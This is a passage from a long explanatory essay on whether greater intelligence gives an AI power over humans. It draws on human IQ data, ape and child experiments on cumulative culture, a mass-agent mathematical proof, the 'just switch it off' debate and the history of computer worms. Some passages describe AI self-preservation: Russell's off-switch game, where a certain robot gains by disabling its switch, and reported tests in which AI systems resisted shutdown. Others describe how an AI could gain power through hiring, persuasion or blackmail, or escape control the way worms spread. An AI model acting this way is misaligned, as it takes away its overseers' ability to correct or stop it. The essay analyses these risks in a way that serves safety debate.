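The sceptics' best data concern differences in intelligence among people. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, or about $200 to $620 per IQ point, which is too little to make them powerful. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than the people they represent. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace also notes that many people who become rich and famous through their minds, such as writers, actors and comedians, do so by displaying their intelligence. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, become rich and famous less often.

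Patel thinks extreme power may have even less to do with skill at abstract problems than with height. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty and lies in an unmarked grave.

The chimpanzee case does not refute any of this, since these points concern people, not apes. But Yudkowsky thinks they tell us nothing about AI, because he regards all humans as occupying "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. In his view, people are like cars of the same make and model with the same engine, and Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. If people differ so little in intelligence, we should expect the differences to have little effect on their power.

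An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a person's power score is the sum of an intelligence score and a score for everything else, such as money, allies and luck. Among people, the intelligence score has a standard deviation of 1, the score for everything else has a standard deviation of 3, and the two are unrelated. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then 1 for intelligence and 9 for everything else. Intelligence therefore accounts for

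1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

of the variation in power, and anyone studying powerful people would conclude that it hardly matters. Now add a being whose intelligence score is 30 above the human average and who is ordinary in every other way. Its power score is also 30 above average, which is about nine and a half standard deviations, since the standard deviation of power is √10, or about 3.2. No human would come close.

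The example assumes that the thirtieth unit of intelligence adds as much power as the first. If Chollet is right about the ball, the thirtieth adds far less. We can't tell which is true from data about people, because no person has a score of 30. Multiplying Grace's dollars per IQ point by some enormous IQ for a machine has the same weakness.

Grace rejects the idea that people are nearly identical in ability. In chess, *Elo ratings* predict how players will score against each other. If two players' ratings differ by d, the stronger player's expected share of the points is 10^(d/400) times the weaker player's. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points, so the best player's expected share is 100,000 times the worst player's. Using informal estimates, she puts an amateur 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. The human range therefore covers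 a large part of the distance from random play to the best human play. Computers also took decades to cross it, reaching amateur level in the 1950s but not beating the world champion until 1997.

Grace's figures are good evidence against the claim that people perform almost equally well. But Yudkowsky's claim was that people's brains are alike, and chess ratings also reflect years of study. A champion and a beginner may have started with very similar brains. If so, Yudkowsky can keep his claim, but he has to accept that similar brains can produce hugely different results, which is close to what Chollet meant by calling intelligence situational.

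An AI may also differ from a clever person in ambition, which is separate from intelligence. Cegłowski's roommate had no power largely because he did not want any. MIRI grants that developers might be able to build AI systems with similarly limited ambitions, and would welcome this. But companies can make money from systems that solve many practical problems quickly and reliably, and nobody has a comparable reason to build such unambitious ones.

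Another difference is that AIs can be copied in large numbers. The computer scientist Boaz (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals much influence, and mentions the sad life of the child prodigy William James Sidis. But he argues that simulating a large population of even average people at high speed would accelerate scientific discovery. Smith makes the same point about today's systems. A company can run more copies of an AI by building more data centres, while nobody can manufacture more human minds at will.

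Patel's own account of power supports this argument. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Trevithick gained little from his intelligence, but having so many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The national comparison is weak evidence that higher IQ makes nations successful, since rich countries can also afford the schools and food that raise test scores. But if intelligence does bring power mainly to groups, the lives of lone geniuses are the wrong evidence about AI. One reader replied to Patel that thousands of nearly identical copies of a far more capable AI could pursue their collective goals in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect.

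The larger side does not always win, at least among people. Yudkowsky recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together in an online forum. He attributes the result to how slowly people share their thoughts through speech. MIRI expects copies of an AI to do better, because each copy could share what it learned with the others almost instantly.

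The sceptics are right about people, but to reach a conclusion about AI they would also have to show that an AI will resemble one clever person in the ways that matter, including how many copies of it there are and what it is trying to do.

### "Power depends on what society lets an agent do"

Most powerful people have power because others cooperate with them. Patel observes that an American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Grace similarly argues that how much someone can do in ordinary life depends on whether they are a citizen, whether anyone employs or pays them, and whether anyone listens. An AI system may have no property, vote or wages, and people may have good reason to distrust it. Grace knows of no reason to assume that greater intelligence will eventually make up for these disadvantages.

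Humans gained power over chimpanzees without needing chimpanzees to employ, pay or trust them, so one group can gain power over another without its cooperation. But an AI would run on computers that people own, and early humans did not depend on chimpanzees in this way. Cegłowski had already mentioned this difference more than a year before Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, when he said that an AI would sit on a server and have to talk to people to get what it wanted. The chimpanzee comparison does not address this claim, so it is better to ask how easily an AI could get people's cooperation.

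MIRI thinks an AI could easily act in the world through an internet connection, which is enough to trade stocks, open an email account, telephone people, rent computers and hire workers. An AI that needed a cat put in a carrier could pay someone to do it through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. People are also much easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and respond to arguments, money and blackmail.

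MIRI's list shows that an AI doesn't need a body to affect the world. It shows less about how much power an AI could get, since billions of people have internet connections and very few of them are powerful. Every item on the list also depends on some person or company that could refuse. Grace, however, imagines a world in which AI systems have few rights but speak persuasively, so people are always at risk of voluntarily handing them power.

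Narayanan and Kapoor have developed this line of thought furthest. They argue that the effects of AI depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate and our distant ancestors could not, although the biological differences between us are slight. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people are powerful because of their technology and not because of their intelligence. The comparison with our ancestors shows that power can grow enormously while brains stay the same, but it doesn't show that brains are irrelevant, because everyone in it has a human one. Chimpanzees have had just as long to develop technology like the steam engine and have not done so.

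Narayanan and Kapoor then divide the path to disaster into two causal steps, from greater capability to greater power, and from greater power to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence, they say, tend to assume that nobody can block the first step, so they concentrate on making sure that powerful systems have good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go on becoming more capable indefinitely, but they want instead to stop that capability from turning into dangerous power.

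Most of their methods are familiar from other kinds of engineering. An organisation can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, and give it access only to the data and tools its task requires. They also expect organisations to test AI on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones. A robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible that broke traffic laws or stole the clips would never be put in charge of a factory, because its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

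The AI Futures Project thinks this describes careful organisations, while the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals are slow to buy AI tools that warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided on it. Society can therefore let an AI do something without anyone having decided that it should. The group also doubts that ordinary precautions would hold against a much more capable opponent, arguing that a good password stops a common criminal but not the Israeli intelligence service.

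The evidence about doctors is the stronger objection, because it concerns things that people have already done. The comparison with spies assumes that AI will become vastly more capable than people with AI tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Another critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies, as Narayanan and Kapoor conclude, because the effects may be gradual only at first.

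So far, AI's effects on society have been gradual. Smith wrote in 2026 that AI models were smarter than people in many respects, and that one had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics. Yet people were still working and collecting their pay much as before, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Unlike comparisons with apes or geniuses, this is direct evidence that very capable AI can exist for a while without transforming society. But it covers a short period, in which people mostly used AI for tasks they had chosen themselves.

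The most recent statement of the position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), puts more emphasis on how large the changes could be. It sorts opinions by two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether *bottlenecks*, such as regulation and the habits of organisations, will hold back its effects. Some people expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks, and others want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan answer yes to both questions and think too few people agree with them. They expect AI to improve quickly, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than its capabilities do.

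They also see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This supports the distinction between AlphaGo Zero's game and the rest of the world, though only for the systems they tested. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. In their view, people can shorten this delay by redesigning trials and the agencies that oversee them. People will often have good reasons to do so, since patients are waiting for the drugs. Anyone who relies on such limits to keep AI from becoming powerful must therefore say which ones people should keep, and why people would keep them when removing them is profitable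 or saves lives.

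## What gave humans power over other animals

Yudkowsky's question to Chollet about chimpanzees is a good guide to AI only if humans gained their power over chimpanzees by being more intelligent. The main rival explanation is *cumulative culture*, which is knowledge and technique that build up beyond what one individual could invent. If human power came mostly from culture, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still lack the source of that power.

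### A sample of one

The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a sample of one. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which are presumably less intelligent, yet they do not rule these animals and are quite often killed by them. Its author, who does not claim expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in an area controls it.

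One case can show that something is possible, but it is weak evidence about the cause. Humans are better than chimpanzees at abstract problems, but they also talk, teach, cook and cooperate with strangers. Any of these abilities might explain their power. To find out which do, we would want to compare species with different combinations of these abilities and see which became powerful, but only humans have.

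The post suggests that a qualitative divide separates humans from other animals, and that differences in intelligence matter much less between animals on the same side of it. There could be another such divide between humans and AI, but the author sees no reason to be, say, 90% confident of that. Several readers thought that what divides humans from other animals is the ability to accumulate knowledge.

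### The case for culture

Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas. Much of what Bob enjoys was produced by intelligence, but mostly that of people who lived between Alice's time and his. Bob can also cooperate with far more people, through banks and the internet, than Alice could at an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence on its own is worth almost nothing, or "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

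The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made a much fuller case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He cites European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. Burke and Wills apparently skipped some of the steps, and both died. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* who summarised the book adds that chimpanzees beat people at some tests of working memory, and at games in which the best strategy is to choose at random.

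In a passage from *Better without AI* included in the same discussion, David Chapman objects that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently without any increase in innate intelligence. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, similarly argues that the increase in power was recent and gradual, and owed as much to cultural as to biological evolution.

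Chapman probably overstates how weak early humans were. Long before anyone farmed, people used fire and had settled Australia, while chimpanzees remained in Africa. But even if early humans had little power, their brains could still have caused what came later. Suppose human technique doubled every 10,000 years for 200,000 years. It would have grown about a millionfold, and half of that growth would have come in the last 10,000 years, although nobody's brain had changed. We should expect a long delay if better brains started a slow accumulation of technique, though the delay does count against the idea that better brains bring power quickly.

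### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two explanations of what is special about human minds. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, children too young for school should do about as well as apes on physical problems and much better on social ones.

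They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The physical tasks included judging which of two quantities was larger and keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved. In the social tasks, participants had to follow someone's gaze, for example, or copy the solution to a problem after watching a demonstration. These are some of the shares of correct responses:

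| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The results fit the cultural explanation well, except that children beat both kinds of ape on the three causal tasks in which they had to make a judgement before acting. Herrmann and colleagues allow that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be a broader kind of intelligence than a talent for learning from others.

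The tie on physical tasks is also less informative than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the comparison does not tell us how a ten-year-old human would do without culture. And the tests may be too coarse. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons unexpectedly did about as well as apes on the same tests. Either apes are hardly more intelligent than monkeys, or the tests can miss a real difference in intelligence, in which case they could also miss one between apes and children.

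### A box with three stages

In a second experiment, Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested for accumulation itself. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012) describes their puzzle box, which had three stages that had to be solved in order. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The animals won carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children won stickers of increasing size.

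Groups of three- and four-year-olds had the box for two and a half hours, and 15 of the 35 children reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and none of the capuchin monkeys did in 53 hours. Training a chimpanzee to solve the whole box and returning her to her group did little to help the others.

The children treated the box as a shared project. They gave one another instructions, such as "push that button there", copied what others did, and on 215 occasions gave away stickers they had won. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received teaching or gifts or had mostly copied others, while seven of the eight who made no progress had none of this help. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity are what make human culture cumulative.

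Victoria Horner, who studies social learning in chimpanzees, wondered in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for sweets. The experiment also lacked a group of children who tried the box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) added this comparison in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*. They gave 35 children of similar age 20 minutes each alone with the same box, and nine reached the last stage. Children in groups still did better on average, but mainly because more of them solved the first stage. Nineteen of the children tested alone never solved it, compared with eight in the groups.

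This weakens the case that the children succeeded because of culture. A quarter of them did alone, in 20 minutes, what almost no chimpanzee did in 30 hours with companions. We cannot tell from the experiment whether they were better at solving the problem individually or had learned about buttons and dials from toys and household gadgets, in which case culture had helped them before the experiment began.

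### What other animals accumulate

Researchers used to think that only humans had cumulative culture, but many now doubt it. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) describes bighorn sheep that people moved to places where earlier herds had died out. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades and generations their migrations grew longer and they became better at reaching the high pastures. Some researchers also see a simple form of cumulative culture in Japanese macaques, which have developed more efficient ways of washing sweet potatoes.

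In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain human dominance. Morgan, quoted in SciTechDaily, suggests instead that animal cultures hit constraints and stop developing, while human culture "just keeps going". Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years without going on to make axes. Open-endedness describes the difference well, but to explain it fully we would also need to know what removed the constraints for humans.

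People who study apes still disagree about how large the difference is. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026) describes a long dispute between researchers who work with captive apes, who have tended to doubt that apes have human-like culture, and those who work with wild apes, who have tended to believe it. The box experiment used captive animals. *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous* (2026) reports evidence that wild chimpanzees learn a broad range of behaviour by watching others. If the wild-ape researchers are right, a difference of degree in how well a species learns and invents could have led to an enormous difference in power.

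### Tasmania's lost tools

If people owe their technology to culture, a group could lose some of it without becoming less intelligent. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand people living there had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and caught fish, but later stopped doing both.

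In a 2004 paper, Henrich explained the loss with a mathematical model. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies fall short, but a few turn out better than the original. The group's average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far the most common result among learners falls below the expert's skill, β is how much their results vary, and N is the number of learners. Larger groups do better because they are more likely to include someone who improves on the expert. The skill declines if the population is smaller than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, that threshold is about 1,700 people. For a harder skill, where α is nine times β, it is about 4,600.

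Critics dispute both the model and the history. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their environment, and that conditions such as climate explain the complexity of tools better than population size does. The Tasmanians may also have given up fishing because getting other food was a better use of their effort. In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence does not support Henrich's link between population and technology.

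Laboratory experiments give the general idea some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) reviews experiments in which people pass on and modify objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. Improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or only partly connected. These results make Henrich's mechanism plausible, but do not establish that it operated in Tasmania. The starving explorers are better evidence for the importance of culture, since nobody doubts that they lacked knowledge their neighbours had.

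### Culture needs a certain kind of mind

A defender of the chimpanzee comparison can reply that the capacity for culture is itself cognitive. Chimpanzees do not become powerful by living among people. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua learned to do many things that he did, but never learned to speak.

The experiments support this reply. Learning from a demonstration, which the toddlers did much better than the apes, is a mental ability, and so is the willingness to give up a familiar method for a better one. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, tested 167 children aged three to five. Most of those who had first learned an inefficient way to open a puzzle box switched when they saw a more efficient one,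 unlike chimpanzees in earlier studies.

Culture also shaped the brain. Henrich argues that cooking and other food processing allowed people to evolve smaller stomachs and larger brains, which in turn supported more culture. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews evidence that human biology and culture have influenced each other since before the earliest archaeological traces of culture, which are about 3.3 million years old. Neither brains nor culture would have produced human power alone, so there may be no good answer to how much of it comes from each.

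The reply supports the claim that intelligence helped to make humans powerful, but it gives less support to the claim that further intelligence will have a similar effect. If a modest improvement in social learning started cumulative culture, which other species could not sustain, then the large gap in power between humans and chimpanzees came from starting that process. AI systems cannot gain the same advantage over humans, because humans already have cumulative culture. AI systems would have to be much better at it, or cross some other threshold that humans have not crossed.

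### What the two explanations imply for AI

If humans gained power over other animals mainly through individual intelligence, a machine more intelligent than any person would be dangerous for much the same reason that humans are dangerous to chimpanzees. A single such machine is less alarming if the main cause was culture. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat more intelligent than a person might save a lot of effort on one research project, but we should not expect it to match the work of a whole society.

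This is a relevant difference between the human case and a lone AI. But to reach a reassuring conclusion about AI in general, a sceptic must also assume that AI systems will not share the advantages of culture. Grace doubts that assumption. AI systems can read much of what humans have written, and Grace's best guess is that they will be better than people at extracting knowledge from it and at coordinating with one another. Some knowledge may be harder for them to get, because people pass it on through habits or build it into factories without writing it down.

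In Henrich's model, copying software would bring α close to zero, so a group of AI systems need never lose a skill. But the model's improvements come from variation, and identical copies might vary very little, which would make β small. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* makes a related point about human culture: "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". A system that could only repeat what people had written would preserve their knowledge without adding to it.

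Vinding offers a different reassurance, which is that humans have concepts, such as those of physics and computation, that would apply to any future intelligence, whereas chimpanzees can hardly understand human science or politics. The difference is real, but understanding something in general terms is not the same as controlling it. A person can know the rules of Go and still be unable to predict AlphaGo Zero's next move.

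### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The best evidence that machines can pool intellectual work comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could develop infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that can use tools and act over many steps, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

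The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and send messages within their groups. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents onto that problem. The staff encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. The agents sent 2.7 million messages.

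This resembles cumulative culture in several ways. The agents started from human knowledge. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that reached infinite speed, but the force they needed was not smooth enough to settle the prize problem. The agents got past that obstacle, so they did more than repeat what they had read. They also used one new result to reach another within days. Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, appears to suggest that OpenAI's effort benefited from work the pair did using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

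As in the first puzzle-box experiment, there was no comparison with individuals working alone. OpenAI did not report how 10,000 agents would have done without exchanging messages, or how one agent would have done with the same amount of computing. The result shows that a large group of agents can extend human knowledge, but not how much of the group's success came from working together.

The agents' work in mathematics is much weaker evidence about power. AI has improved rapidly in easily checked subjects such as mathematics, but gaining influence is an open-ended task. The agents worked in isolation and under monitoring, on problems that people had chosen. Quanta Magazine reports that the computing cost several million dollars, by one OpenAI researcher's estimate, and that such results have no immediate practical consequences.

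Any influence the proof brought went to OpenAI rather than to the agents. This fits Grace's expectation that the owners of AI systems will usually sell the systems' work and keep the proceeds, so the systems will not steadily accumulate money or private knowledge. Grace adds that the systems might still take power in the long run as they become more capable.

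## "We can just switch it off" and the record of harmful software

OpenAI's staff could stop the agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem at any time, because the agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Many people find this kind of control reassuring, since even a very clever program needs electricity and a machine, and people can take both away. The usual reply is that people have never got rid of computer worms and viruses, which also run on machines that people own.

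### Who makes the argument

Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on BBC radio, asked where humans would be if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. He said that even if humans could keep the machines in their place, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not say whether turning off the power would work.

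Later writers relied more on the argument that people could switch AI off. When Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned about AI, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that they would then turn the computers off. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, quoted Schmidt with approval in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). Shermer argued that AI was developing slowly enough for people to build in checks at each stage. In Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (2024), he still expected people to have time to reprogram an AI before it got out of control.

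Shermer also cites the engineer Alan Winfield, who thinks disaster is improbable because it requires five things to happen in turn. People must build an AI as capable as a human, it must come to understand fully how it works, it must make itself superintelligent, it must start consuming resources, and people must "fail to pull the plug". The number of steps alone is weak evidence that disaster is improbable. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%, but at 90% each it is 59%. The earlier steps also make the last one more likely, since a superintelligent AI would presumably be harder to unplug than an ordinary one.

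Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that AI would advance gradually, perhaps to the level of a rat's brain. Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* reports his argument that such an AI would not take over the world because it would still run in a data centre "with an off switch". TechSpot also reports his different argument about more capable machines. He said that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one, and that engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

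A 2023 LessWrong post, *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, sums up the sceptics' view as "Just turn the computer off, bro", and gives Shermer and Noah Smith as examples. Smith's argument was slightly different. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he wrote that large language models "only fire up their processors when a human tells them to say stuff", which would mean that nothing was running by itself that anyone would need to turn off. He allowed that a different kind of AI might one day kill everyone. Three years later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he wrote that he had probably been right about chatbots but had failed to foresee that the same models would write code, largely without human help. Agents built on language models now work for days at a time, so his original reason for calm does not apply to them.

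Schmidt and Shermer claim that people would notice the danger in time, and LeCun's remark about the switch concerned a machine no smarter than a rat. None of these people claims that humans could switch off every possible AI.

### Russell's answer

The stronger claim, that "we can always just switch it off", is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, according to the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). Russell answers that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of the switch and taken steps to protect itself. He argues that it would do this even without a fear of death, because it would know that it could not achieve whatever goal people had given it once it was off.

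In 2016 Russell and three colleagues had worked out when this reasoning holds, using what they called the off-switch game. A robot has a plan, and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to stop it. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it will cost them 20. Acting at once is worth, on average,

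0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the plan is good and will stop the robot when it is bad, letting them decide is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

Now suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10. It has nothing to learn from the person, whose intervention can only reduce that value. If the person presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, letting them decide is worth 9, so the robot does better by disabling the switch if doing so loses less than 1 in value. Russell therefore blames the problem on machines that pursue a fixed goal with certainty, and wants engineers to stop building such machines.

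In the game, the robot can by assumption disable the switch if it has a reason to. Russell argues that a real machine could too, because people can no more "just" switch off a superintelligent machine than they can beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. This is a good reply to the word "just", which makes a hard task sound easy. But a player losing to AlphaGo could have unplugged it, and AlphaGo's skill at Go would not have prevented that.

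Switching off a superintelligent AI might be as hard as beating AlphaGo at Go or as easy as unplugging AlphaGo, depending on what the AI can reach, such as other computers, money, or people willing to help it. Russell's answer therefore assumes that enough intelligence would bring that kind of access, which is part of the dispute about whether intelligence confers power. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that some AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests. This is evidence about what such systems may attempt, but much weaker evidence about what they could achieve.

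### The comparison with worms and viruses

The counter-parody has an advantage over Russell's answer, because it concerns software that already exists. A *worm* copies itself from computer to computer over a network. A *virus* spreads inside files that people pass on, and a *botnet* is a group of hijacked computers that someone controls from a distance. Here are the strong version of the off-switch argument and its parallel:

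- Every AI runs on computers, and people can turn computers off. So people can always stop an AI.
- Every worm runs on computers, and people can turn computers off. So people can always stop a worm.

The premises are equally true in both cases. The reasoning is flawed because no one can turn off all the computers, even though each has someone who can turn it off. The owners live in different countries, most do not know they have the worm, and each would rather keep their own machine running. Turning off one computer achieves almost nothing if the worm has copies on a million of them.

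Whether people really have failed to stop worms is a question of history, and the outbreaks went very differently from one another.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program, now known as the Morris worm, that spread by guessing passwords and exploiting faults in mail software and other common programs. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris had made the worm check whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could have kept it out by faking a copy, so he made it install itself one time in seven even when it detected one. Copies accumulated and severely slowed the machines. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analysed the worm and sent out fixes within about a day, and the outbreak was largely over within a few days. Many institutions had disconnected from the network to protect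 themselves, which made it harder for them to receive the fixes.

**Conficker (2008 onwards).** Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw that this worm exploited a month before the worm appeared, but it still infected millions of computers. Each day, infected computers calculated the same list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The makers needed to register only one of the names to regain control, so a group of companies and researchers began registering them first. The makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day and let infected computers pass updates directly to one another. The defenders then recruited the organisations that run national domains around the world to block the names. The makers eventually abandoned the botnet after doing little with it, but Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found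 that nearly a million computers still carried the worm six years later.

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began to encrypt people's files and demand payment to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the name for about eleven dollars to track the worm, not knowing that this would stop it. The outbreak slowed within hours, but registering the name did not restore files that were already encrypted, and altered versions of the worm followed. In August 2018 one of them halted production at factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

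**Emotet (2014 onwards).** Emotet began as a program for stealing bank details and grew into a botnet whose owners sold access to other criminals. In January 2021 police forces from eight countries took over several hundred of its servers. The US Justice Department counted about 1.6 million infected computers in the preceding months. German police later used the captured system to send infected computers an update that removed Emotet. It came back in November 2021 through computers that another botnet had hijacked. By March 2022 researchers at the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines.

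### What these outbreaks show about switching off

These cases refute the claim that harmful software is always easy to stop. Hutchins was lucky that WannaCry's makers had left in its code a way to stop it, and Emotet survived a police operation that seized its servers.

The record of harmful software does not show that such software cannot be stopped. The Morris worm was gone in days. When Emotet returned after a raid, it had about 8% as many machines as before. Conficker survived for years partly because it did so little harm that owners had no reason to look for it. People would presumably have tried harder to remove it if it had been killing someone. Its surviving copies could not do much, since nobody was giving them instructions. A program can therefore be impossible to eradicate in practice without being out of control in any frightening sense.

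The list also has a selection bias. Security companies find hundreds of thousands of new harmful programs every day, and almost all of them disappear without anyone outside the industry hearing their names. People remember Conficker because it was unusually hard to deal with.

Defenders in the four cases repaired faults, registered domain names and seized servers. None won by turning computers off. Shutting machines down also caused disruption of its own. WannaCry disrupted about 80 of the 236 trusts that ran hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service. More than half of those 80 had no infected computers, but many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Gruetzemacher sorts disasters involving AI by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". The history of worms provides plenty of evidence that regaining control can be costly,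 but very little that it can be impossible.

### Size and hardware

Large AI models differ from worms in an obvious way: they are enormous. WannaCry took up less than 4 megabytes. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that a Chinese company released in January 2025, takes up about 400 gigabytes in a compressed form, or roughly 100,000 times as much. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the two would take:

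- WannaCry: about 0.3 seconds
- DeepSeek-R1: 3.2 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours

Worms spread so fast in large part because they are small. Slammer, which spread in January 2003, was only 376 bytes long. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes Slammer had infected most of the machines it could. It was stored only in a computer's working memory, so switching a machine off and on again removed it, but the machine could be reinfected within minutes if its owner had not repaired the fault.

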